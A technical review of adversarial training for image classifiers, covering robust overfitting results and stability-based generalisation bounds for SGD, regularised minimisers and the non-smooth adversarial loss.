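# Algorithmic stability of adversarial training and its link to generalisation bounds

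## Adversarial training and its gap between training and test robustness

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier robust by fitting it to inputs that an attack has altered to raise the model's error. Neural networks trained this way usually withstand the attack far better on their training examples than on new ones. Algorithmic stability is a tool from learning theory for bounding such gaps. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model, and a stable algorithm cannot do much better on its training data than on fresh data from the same source.

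### Adversarial examples, the adversarial loss and the training loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the best-known case, in which adding an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph changes the label assigned by the image classifier GoogLeNet. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon". Another network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

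Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the standard loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x with label y. The adversarial loss is the largest standard loss over all inputs within distance ε of x:

$$h(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y)$$

The allowed inputs form a ball of radius ε around x. Most experiments measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), and some use Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

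Adversarial training minimises the average of h over the training set, which makes it a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a deep network nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, so an attack has to approximate it. The cheapest one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were exactly linear in x, this step would land on the worst point of the ℓ∞ ball, because the best move would push every coordinate to its limit in whichever direction raises the loss. Real networks are not linear. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) therefore treats FGSM as a one-step scheme for the inner maximum and replaces it with a stronger multi-step one, projected gradient descent (PGD):

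$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here s is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the ball. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts at a random point in the ball. A common setting is ten steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255, which is enough to cross the ball.

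Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Draw a training example (x, y) and run the attack against the current parameters θₜ, which gives a perturbed input x̃.
2. Hold x̃ fixed and update the parameters by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇ℓ(θₜ; x̃, y), where the gradient is in θ and α is the step size of training.

The perturbed input depends on θₜ, but the gradient in step 2 ignores that dependence. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, note that standard implementations do the same. When the attack finds the worst input exactly, and only one input attains the maximum, ignoring the dependence does not change the gradient, and the loop is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on h. With PGD, the loop only approximates this. Either way, the only change from ordinary training is that x̃ replaces x. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift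 the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that repeating a multi-step attack for every batch takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Risks, gaps and the shape of the loss

Suppose a training set S holds n examples drawn independently from some distribution D. The training risk (also "empirical risk") is the average adversarial loss on S, and the population risk is the expected adversarial loss on a new example from D:

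$$R_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad R_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, h(\theta; x, y)$$

Let A(S) be the parameters that training algorithm A returns on training set S. The robust generalisation gap is the expected value of R_D(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) over the draw of S and the randomness of A. Replacing h with ℓ gives the generalisation gap for ordinary learning.

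Researchers cannot evaluate h exactly in experiments either. They report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack such as PGD. Since PGD can miss the worst input, this figure may be higher than the accuracy under the strongest attack. To handle this mismatch, Tian and Mao define the gap for any attack map, meaning any rule that turns an input, its label and the current parameters into a perturbed input. The gap in h is the special case in which the rule always returns the worst input.

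Whether we can prove that the gap is small depends on the shape of the loss as a function of θ. The proofs repeatedly use four properties, which the one-dimensional functions |θ| and θ² can illustrate.

- A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. |θ| is Lipschitz with L = 1. θ² is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because it gets steeper without limit.
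- It is smooth with constant β if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. θ² has gradient 2θ, so β = 2, whereas the slope of |θ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.
- It is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Both |θ| and θ² are convex; a sine wave is not.
- It is strongly convex with constant μ if it stays convex after one subtracts (μ/2)‖θ‖². θ² passes with μ = 2, and |θ| fails because its arms are straight.

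Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, place their Lipschitz and smoothness conditions on the standard loss, as do Tian and Mao. The adversarial loss then has the same Lipschitz constant in θ, and it is convex wherever the standard loss is. It need not be smooth, because taking a maximum can make the gradient jump. The loss of a deep network is not convex in θ, so results for convex losses apply to a simpler problem than the one in the experiments.

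### What Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as their computing budget allows, because test loss tends to keep falling along with training loss. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that doing this in adversarial training substantially reduces test robustness.

In their main CIFAR-10 run, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They used SGD with batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of α = 0.1, which they divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Both training and testing used a 10-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in α, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, even though the robust training loss kept falling. They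 named this robust overfitting.

Robust overfitting occurs when robust test accuracy falls during training while robust training accuracy still rises. This is narrower than having a large gap between training and test robustness, which can also happen while test robustness is improving, so long as training robustness improves faster.

The pattern held on all four datasets that Rice and colleagues tried. The accuracies below are 100 minus their reported test errors for ℓ∞ attacks. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy.

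| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy, best → final (%) | Standard accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 → 54.4 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 → 48.6 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 → 21.4 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 → 14.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 |

On the first three datasets, accuracy on unaltered images improved slightly while robustness fell, so anyone tracking only standard accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet row is weaker evidence because the experimenters continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and the final figures are very noisy (a standard deviation of about 9 points for robust accuracy and 14 for standard accuracy). Robust accuracy also fell on every dataset under ℓ2 attacks, by 1.2 points on SVHN at the least and 31.8 on ImageNet at the most.

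The sudden change in α does not explain the decline in test robustness. Smoother schedules made the curves smoother but did not prevent the decline, and their best checkpoints were worse. On SVHN, where α started lower, the decline began before α had dropped. Network size does not explain it either. Wider networks reached better robust accuracy, but at every width the final model was clearly less robust than the best checkpoint during training.

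The usual remedies for overfitting did little. With a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, Rice and colleagues tried penalties on parameter size and two forms of data augmentation: cutout, which masks patches of an image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. The best of these reached 51.2% robust accuracy when trained to the end, while early stopping alone gave 53.1%. They chose the stopping point on 1,000 held-out training images. Choosing it by test accuracy instead would have added only 0.2 points, so selection on the test set does not explain the peak. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images that had machine-generated labels, which gave 59.8%.

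Some claimed improvements over plain PGD training also disappear when that training is stopped early. TRADES, a method that balances standard against robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack. Plain PGD training of the same architecture, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7% against the same attack.

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. It occurs in training with a one-step attack, when the model still resists that attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a run in which accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% over 75 batches, while clean accuracy kept rising. Testing the training images with a stronger attack immediately reveals this failure, whereas robust overfitting appears under the same attack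 used in training, and only on test data. Robust overfitting can also occur in FGSM training. Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall from 46.3% to 40.2% even with the attack's step size small enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### Robust overfitting in later work

The phenomenon is easy to reproduce. Tian and Mao found it with a weaker attack, 3-step PGD, where test error under that attack began to rise after epoch 100. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The thesis also reports that BETA-AT, an alternative formulation of adversarial training, performs about as well at its last checkpoint as at its best. BETA-AT was only comparable to early-stopped baselines, so its advantage is that it avoids the decline, not that it reaches a higher peak.

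Changing the optimiser has not removed the problem. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its updates, on a measure that counts an image as correct only if it survives attacks in several norms. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon reached about 40–44%, against 25–35% for SGD and 30–38% for AdamW, another common optimiser. Several of the Muon runs still overfitted late in training.

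*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last one. The images that lose their robustness are still classified correctly without an attack, but the margin around them shrinks, which the paper attributes to memorised noise. This agrees with the 2020 results, where standard accuracy stayed steady.

The most useful later observation for the theory is that the severity of robust overfitting depends on the radius ε. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with ε equal to 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255. Robust overfitting was mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. Xiao and colleagues had already found that robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε. They kept the step size α fixed at 0.01 throughout, so the drop in step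 size is not necessary to trigger robust overfitting.

Beyond 8/255 the trend turns. Between the best and the last checkpoint, Wei and colleagues measured these falls in robust accuracy:

| ε | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 |

This may be partly arithmetic, since a model that peaks at 31% has less room to fall. The fall is between 10% and 12% of the peak at all three radii. Even so, a theory in which the damage grows steadily with ε fits better up to 8/255 than above it.

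Ordinary training also overfits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a gap of 5% between training and test performance soon after the first drop in α. But such a gap seldom comes with a long decline in test accuracy, and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) give a theoretical account of why it stays modest. In *Train faster, generalize better*, they proved that models trained by a stochastic gradient method for few iterations have vanishing generalisation error, provided that the loss is Lipschitz and smooth. Adversarial training runs the same kind of update on the same images, which leaves open why the same optimiser overfits so much more when the inputs are perturbed.

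## How the stability of a training algorithm bounds its generalisation error

Hardt and colleagues proved their guarantee for SGD by comparing two training runs. Both runs start from the same point and use the same random seed, but one of the n training examples differs between them. The closer the two models' losses are on every input, whichever example is changed, the tighter the bound on the generalisation gap.

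### Uniform stability and argument stability

Write z for an example (x, y), and call two training sets S and S′ neighbours if they have the same size and differ in at most one example. Let h(θ; z) be any loss; the adversarial loss is one case. The uniform stability of an algorithm A is the largest expected change in loss between neighbours:

$$\rho = \sup_{S,\,S',\,z} \mathbb{E}_A\big[h(A(S); z) - h(A(S'); z)\big]$$

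The expectation is over A's random choices, such as the order in which it visits the examples. The supremum (the largest value) is over all neighbouring datasets and all examples z, including datasets that the distribution D would almost never produce. Despite the name, a larger ρ means a less stable algorithm.

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability for deterministic algorithms. Its definition removes a training example, while the one above replaces it. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it can change the loss by at most twice as much as removal can. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to algorithms that make random choices. Hardt and colleagues used the definition above, and later work on adversarial training follows them.

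Argument stability measures the distance between the parameters instead:

$$\delta = \sup_{S,\,S'} \mathbb{E}_A\,\|A(S) - A(S')\|$$

where both runs use the same random seed. If h is Lipschitz in θ with constant L, a distance of δ between the parameters can change the loss by at most Lδ, so ρ ≤ Lδ. The converse fails. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their weights, can move the parameters a long way without changing a single prediction. A large δ is therefore weak evidence of instability, but most proofs bound δ because it is easier to track during training.

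At one extreme, an algorithm that returns the same model whatever its training data has ρ = 0. At the other, an algorithm that stores its training examples, with loss 0 on those and 1 on everything else, has ρ = 1, because replacing a training example raises the loss on that example from 0 to 1.

Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss just counts errors, a deterministic algorithm can only have ρ = 0 or ρ = 1, and ρ = 0 requires that its predictions never depend on the data. They instead use a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the classifier becomes more confident in the right label. This loss is never below the error count, so a bound on its population risk also bounds the error rate. Robust accuracy is also computed by counting errors, so stability theory bounds the robust accuracies in Rice and colleagues' experiments only indirectly, through a continuous loss.

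### Why the expected gap is at most ρ

The proof replaces a training example with a fresh one. Draw a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and, independently, n more examples z₁′, …, zₙ′ from the same distribution. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′.

1. The model A(S) has never seen zᵢ′, so its expected loss on zᵢ′ is its expected population risk.
2. The examples zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves every expectation unchanged. The expected loss of A(S) on its own training example zᵢ therefore equals the expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on *its* training example zᵢ′.
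3. Subtracting the training loss from the population loss and averaging over i gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(A(S)) - R_S(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S); z_i') - h(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\big]$$

Each term on the right compares two models trained on neighbouring datasets, evaluated on the same example. No term can exceed ρ, so the expected gap is at most ρ. Swapping the two datasets shows that it is at least −ρ.

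The expected generalisation gap exactly equals the average amount by which including an example in the training set lowers the loss on that example. Only the last step loses information, because it replaces an average over typical datasets with the worst case over all datasets. An algorithm with a large ρ can therefore still generalise well on real data, so proving that ρ is large does not prove that the generalisation gap is large.

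### SGD on a smooth convex loss

Hardt and colleagues bounded ρ for SGD, an algorithm that people use, by following two runs in parallel. Let θₜ and θₜ′ be the parameters after t steps on S and S′, and let dₜ be the distance between them. Both runs start at the same point, so d₀ = 0, and at every step both draw the example at the same position in their datasets. Assume for now that h is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth.

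With probability 1 − 1/n, the position drawn holds the same example in both datasets. Both runs then apply the same update, G(θ) = θ − α∇h(θ; z), to different parameters. Write g and g′ for the gradients at θ and θ′. For a convex and smooth function, the inner product of g − g′ with θ − θ′ is at least ‖g − g′‖²/β. Expanding the square gives

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|^2 = \|\theta-\theta'\|^2 - 2\alpha\langle g-g',\,\theta-\theta'\rangle + \alpha^2\|g-g'\|^2$$

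$$\le \|\theta-\theta'\|^2 - \alpha\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}-\alpha\Big)\|g-g'\|^2$$

The last term cannot increase the distance as long as α ≤ 2/β. An update with this property is called non-expansive. Xiao and colleagues, among others, state the condition as α ≤ 1/β, which is stricter than necessary. For the loss θ², where β = 2, the update multiplies θ by 1 − 2α. A step size of 0.1 therefore shrinks the distance between two runs by 20%, a step size of 1 preserves it, and a larger step size increases it.

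With probability 1/n, the runs draw the one position where the datasets differ. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but neither is longer than L, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Combining the two cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{t+1} \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\mathbb{E}\,d_t + \frac{1}{n}\big(\mathbb{E}\,d_t + 2\alpha_t L\big) = \mathbb{E}\,d_t + \frac{2\alpha_t L}{n}$$

Adding this up over T steps bounds δ, and multiplying by L bounds ρ:

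$$\delta \le \frac{2L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t, \qquad \rho \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With L = 1, n = 50,000 (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set), α = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the step sizes sum to 10, so ρ ≤ 2 × 10/50,000 = 0.0004. This bound is small because SGD samples the differing example an average of only 0.02 times in 1,000 draws, and each time it can push the runs apart by at most 0.02.

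The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, so taking twice as many steps of half the size leaves it unchanged. It does not depend on the number of parameters, and the proof does not require SGD to have found a good solution.

The bound also holds for batches of any size, as Feldman and Vondrák (2019) prove in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. A batch of k examples is k times as likely to contain the differing one, but averaging divides that example's influence by k. This allows a rough comparison with the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues. That run used batches of 128 for 200 epochs, and its step sizes sum to about 4,100. Plain SGD with these steps on a smooth convex loss with L = 1 would have ρ ≤ 0.165. About 95% of the sum comes from the 100 epochs before the first drop in α, yet robust test accuracy declined only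 after that drop. The sum alone therefore cannot explain when robust overfitting starts.

If h is also strongly convex with constant λ and α ≤ 1/β, each update in which the runs draw the same example multiplies their distance by at most 1 − αλ, so the effect of earlier differences fades. The recursion becomes a geometric series with a finite limit, and Hardt and colleagues obtain ρ ≤ 2L²/(λn) for any number of training steps. Their version of SGD projects the parameters back into a bounded region after each step, because a strongly convex function cannot be Lipschitz on the whole space.

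### Without convexity

For a loss that is smooth but not convex, the inner-product inequality fails. Two runs on either side of a ridge in the loss move away from each other even when they draw the same example. Smoothness still limits how fast they separate, because their gradients differ by at most β times the distance between them, so each such update multiplies that distance by at most 1 + αβ.

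With a constant step size, this factor compounds. For α = 0.01 and β = 1, it is 1.01 per step and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. In the worked example above, the same recursion then gives ρ ≤ 0.84 instead of ρ ≤ 0.0004, and a bound that large is useless if the loss lies between 0 and 1.

Hardt and colleagues get a better bound by making two changes. They let the step sizes shrink, with αₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c, so that the growth factors from step t₀ to step T multiply to at most about (T/t₀)^(βc), a power of T instead of an exponential. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first draws the differing example. The chance of that happening within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

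$$\rho \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}$$

where the first term covers the runs that meet the example early and the second covers the rest. A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. Choosing t₀ to approximately minimise the sum gives

$$\rho \le \frac{(2cL^2)^{1-\kappa}\,T^{\kappa}}{\kappa\,(n-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}$$

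*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and other later papers abbreviate the non-convex bound to order T^κ/n, where κ lies between 0 and 1. This bound requires shrinking step sizes, and with the same step sizes the convex bound grows more slowly, like log T. With a constant step size the convex bound grows linearly in T, which is faster than T^κ, but the non-convex bound does not cover that case. For L = β = c = 1 and n = 50,000, with shrinking step sizes, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the convex bound from 0.0003 to 0.0006 and the non-convex one from 0.0018 to 0.057.

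The non-convex bound vanishes as n grows, provided that T grows more slowly than n^(1 + 1/(βc)). This allows almost n² steps, or many passes over the data, when βc = 1, but little more than a fixed number of passes when βc is large. The guarantee does not cover full-batch gradient descent, because it uses the differing example from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for it on non-convex losses.

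They also trained pairs of real networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between the networks' parameters every 100 updates. The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where their theory allows exponential growth, and they call their bounds pessimistic. The distance also tended to rise and fall with the generalisation error, and halving the step size roughly halved that error. On ImageNet, the parameters diverged much faster when the differing example came at the start of training, as the argument about early steps predicts. All of these networks were trained on unperturbed inputs, so the experiments support stability as an explanation of ordinary generalisation but do not test whether it also explains generalisation in adversarial training.

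Several common techniques improve the constants in the bounds. Weight decay at rate λ, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, replaces β with β − λ. Gradient clipping caps L, and dropout, which zeroes part of the gradient at random, reduces it. Hardt and colleagues were less sure about momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one. They thought it might speed up training but worsen generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) is more optimistic about momentum.

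### Exact minimisers of a strongly convex objective

Bousquet and Elisseeff's older results do not follow the path of an optimiser at all. They concern algorithms that return the exact minimiser of a regularised training objective, as support vector machines and ridge regression do. Consider the objective

$$F_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta; z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

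with h convex and L-Lipschitz, which makes F_S strongly convex with constant λ. Let θ̂ and θ̂′ be the minimisers of F_S and F_S′, and let d be the distance between them. A strongly convex function rises at least quadratically away from its minimum, so

$$F_S(\hat\theta') \ge F_S(\hat\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}d^2, \qquad F_{S'}(\hat\theta) \ge F_{S'}(\hat\theta') + \frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$$

Add the two inequalities. The objectives F_S and F_S′ share the regulariser and n − 1 of the examples, so everything cancels except the terms for the example zᵢ and its replacement zᵢ′:

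$$\lambda d^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\Big[h(\hat\theta'; z_i) - h(\hat\theta; z_i) + h(\hat\theta; z_i') - h(\hat\theta'; z_i')\Big] \le \frac{2Ld}{n}$$

Dividing by λd gives d ≤ 2L/(λn), so ρ ≤ 2L²/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the minimisers are at most 0.004 apart.

The derivation never uses the gradient of h, so h need not be smooth. This matters even for ordinary learning, because the bound covers the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which has a kink. Xiao and colleagues (2024) state the result in this form. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for kernel methods is half as large because they remove an example instead of replacing it.

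The result above assumes an exact minimiser. A point whose objective value is within τ of the minimum can be as far as √(2τ/λ) from the minimiser. To keep this distance within L/(λn) in each run, the optimiser has to reduce τ to L²/(2λn²), which is 0.00000002 in the example above. If the optimiser stops earlier, its stability requires a separate argument.

### Excess risk

A small gap does not make a good model. The algorithm that ignores its data has no gap and may be wrong about everything. A more useful target is the excess risk, which compares the trained model θ̂ with the parameters θ* that have the lowest population risk. Let θ̄ be the minimiser of the training risk. Then

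$$R_D(\hat\theta) - R_D(\theta^*) = \big[R_D(\hat\theta) - R_S(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[R_S(\hat\theta) - R_S(\bar\theta)\big] + \big[R_S(\bar\theta) - R_S(\theta^*)\big] + \big[R_S(\theta^*) - R_D(\theta^*)\big]$$

The third bracket is never positive because θ̄ minimises R_S, and the fourth averages to zero because θ* does not depend on S. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the generalisation gap plus the optimisation error (the second bracket). Stability bounds the gap, and standard convergence theory bounds the optimisation error.

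Running SGD for more steps lowers the bound on its optimisation error but raises the bound on its generalisation gap. Suppose SGD starts at distance r from a minimiser of a smooth convex training risk and returns the average of its iterates. Its optimisation error is at most r²/(2αT) + αL²/2. For constant steps, averaging also halves the stability bound, to about αTL²/n. In the worked example, with r = 1, the gap is at most 0.0002, mostly because there has been so little training, and the bound on the optimisation error is 0.055.

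Hardt and colleagues choose α to minimise the sum, which gives

$$\frac{rL}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}}$$

After one pass over the data (T = n), this is √3·rL/√n, or about 0.008 in the example. With more passes it falls towards √2·rL/√n. The classical analysis of SGD gives the slightly better rL/√n, but only for a single pass, because it requires a fresh example at every step. The stability analysis also covers repeated passes, which people use to train networks in practice.

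Regularised minimisers face the same trade-off through λ. A larger λ makes the minimiser more stable but makes it fit the data less closely, which adds at most λ‖θ*‖²/2 to the error. The two sources of error balance when λ is of order 1/√n. In both cases the smallest total error is of order 1/√n, and so is ρ.

The excess risk is measured from R_D(θ*), which for the adversarial loss can itself be high. No stability bound lowers that floor.

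### From the average dataset to a single one

The results so far concern the average over possible training sets. In practice there is only one training set, and its gap could be large even when the average gap is near zero, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Feldman and Vondrák also point out that people often train many models and choose among them by training error, and the chosen model may not behave like the average one. High-probability bounds address this by limiting the gap on all but a fraction q of training sets.

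Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the first such bound for uniformly stable algorithms. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2ρ + 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a quantity with this property rarely strays from its mean by much more than √n times the largest such change, so the deviation is of order ρ√n + 1/√n. When ρ is of order 1/n, the deviation is of order 1/√n, which is the best rate one could hope for. But the best choices of α and λ above make ρ of order 1/√n, and the bound then stays constant as n grows.

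In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Feldman and Vondrak (2018) replaced the term ρ√n with √ρ. A year later, in the paper that also covers batches, they reduced it to ρ times logarithms of n and 1/q. In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) then removed one of the logarithmic factors with a shorter proof. The last column below gives each bound's value at n = 50,000, ρ = 1/√n ≈ 0.0045 and q = 0.05, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

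| Source | Bound on the gap, up to a constant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (ρ√n + 1/√n) · √log(1/q) | 1.74 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√ρ + 1/√n) · √log(1/q) | 0.12 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ρ · log n · log(n/q) + √(log(1/q)/n) | 0.68 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ρ · log n · log(1/q) + √(log(1/q)/n) | 0.15 |

The 2019 bounds are tighter for large n, but at the size of CIFAR-10 the logarithms cancel the advantage. With these constants, the bound of Bousquet and colleagues becomes tighter than the 2018 one at around 200,000 examples. The true constants could change that number a lot, so the values only illustrate how much the logarithms matter.

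Little improvement is possible in general, because *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) shows that no bound based on uniform stability alone can be smaller than order ρ + 1/√n for losses in this range. The 1/√n term comes from sampling noise. Even for a fixed model, the average loss on n examples varies by about that much from one dataset to the next. In the worked example, the expected gap was at most 0.0004, but the noise at n = 50,000 is of order 0.0045, so an experimenter with one dataset could not detect the gap. The noise matters less for bounding how far a model's risk is from the best possible risk, where *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) shows that uniform stability can give high-probability bounds of order log n/n.

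The analysis of SGD needs one more step because SGD draws examples at random, and an unlucky run may draw the differing example several times. Feldman and Vondrák show that this is rare enough to worsen the bound by at most a logarithmic factor. The problem disappears if the algorithm shuffles the data and goes through it in passes, because it then uses each example exactly once per pass.

### The same proofs with the adversarial loss

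The swap proof requires that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that h(θ; z) depends only on the parameters and a single example. The adversarial loss meets the second condition because the maximum over the ball around x is part of h. The swapped examples are still unperturbed, since the attack happens inside the loss. The expected robust generalisation gap is therefore at most ρ, where ρ is defined with the adversarial loss as h. Xiao and colleagues accordingly state their stability theorems for a general loss and then substitute the adversarial one.

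The swap proof also works when PGD replaces the exact maximum, because the loss after a PGD attack is still a function of θ and z. If the attack starts from a random point, the proof also averages over that point. The step from δ to ρ is less certain to hold because it needs a Lipschitz loss. The exact maximum has the same Lipschitz constant L as the standard loss, but the loss after an approximate attack may not, because a small change in θ can make PGD return a quite different input.

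If the standard loss is convex, the bound for exact minimisers also holds for adversarial training, so the minimisers of the regularised adversarial objective again differ by at most 2L/(λn). The perturbation radius ε affects this bound only through the Lipschitz constant L, which must hold for every input in the perturbation ball. For logistic regression with Euclidean perturbations, L is the largest norm of a perturbed input, so it grows by at most ε. Adversarial training is therefore hardly less stable than ordinary training when the loss is convex, the regularisation is fixed and the optimiser reaches the exact minimum.

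In the convex analysis of SGD, the distance between two runs grows by at most 2αL in a step where they draw different examples. This bound still holds for the adversarial loss, since it needs only the Lipschitz constant L. However, the update is no longer guaranteed to be non-expansive, because that requires a smooth loss. Where the gradient of the adversarial loss jumps, two runs at almost the same point can step in different directions even when they draw the same example.

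## The view that non-differentiable losses make adversarial training unstable

In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), Xing, Song and Cheng attribute the poor generalisation of adversarial training to these gradient jumps. They argue that taking the worst case over perturbed inputs can make a smooth loss non-smooth, and that gradient descent can be much less stable on non-smooth losses. The second claim relies on a proof for ordinary training by Bassily, Feldman and colleagues in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020).

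### How a maximum creates gradient jumps

If a single input in the ball attains the maximum, the gradient of the adversarial loss h is the gradient of the standard loss ℓ at that input. As θ moves, the worst input may drift, and then the gradient of h changes gradually. But a distant input can also overtake the current worst one. At that moment both inputs have the same loss, so h is continuous, but their losses may have different slopes in θ, and then the gradient of h jumps. The kink in |θ| arises this way, because |θ| is the maximum of the straight lines θ and −θ, which cross at zero. (A loss that is strongly concave in the input avoids this, because its worst input is unique and moves gradually.)

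Linear regression allows an exact calculation. The model predicts xᵀθ, and the standard loss is (xᵀθ − y)². A perturbation u changes the prediction by uᵀθ, which can take any value between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖ when u lies in a Euclidean ball of radius ε. The worst perturbation moves the prediction as far as possible from y, so

$$h(\theta; x, y) = \big(|x^\top\theta - y| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

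Suppose a model has one parameter, the only example is x = y = 1, and ε = 0.5. The attack can then replace x with any number from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Range of θ | Worst input | h(θ) | Slope of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 1.5 | (1 − 1.5θ)² | reaches −3 at θ = 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.5θ)² | goes from −1 to −0.5 |
| above 1 | 1.5 | (1.5θ − 1)² | starts at 1.5 |

The slope jumps from −3 to −1 at θ = 0 and from −0.5 to 1.5 at θ = 1, whereas the standard loss, (θ − 1)², is smooth everywhere. For other values of ε, the slope jumps by 4ε at both points.

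At θ = 0 the model ignores its input, so every perturbed input has the same loss. At θ = 1 the model fits the example exactly, and an overshoot is as bad as an undershoot. Xing and colleagues list both situations as general sources of non-smoothness. Some parameter values cause a jump regardless of the data. Examples that the model fits almost perfectly also cause one, because the loss is then nearly flat in the input and the attack has no preferred direction. Training tends to move towards this second kind of jump, which in the example occurs at θ = 1, the minimum of h.

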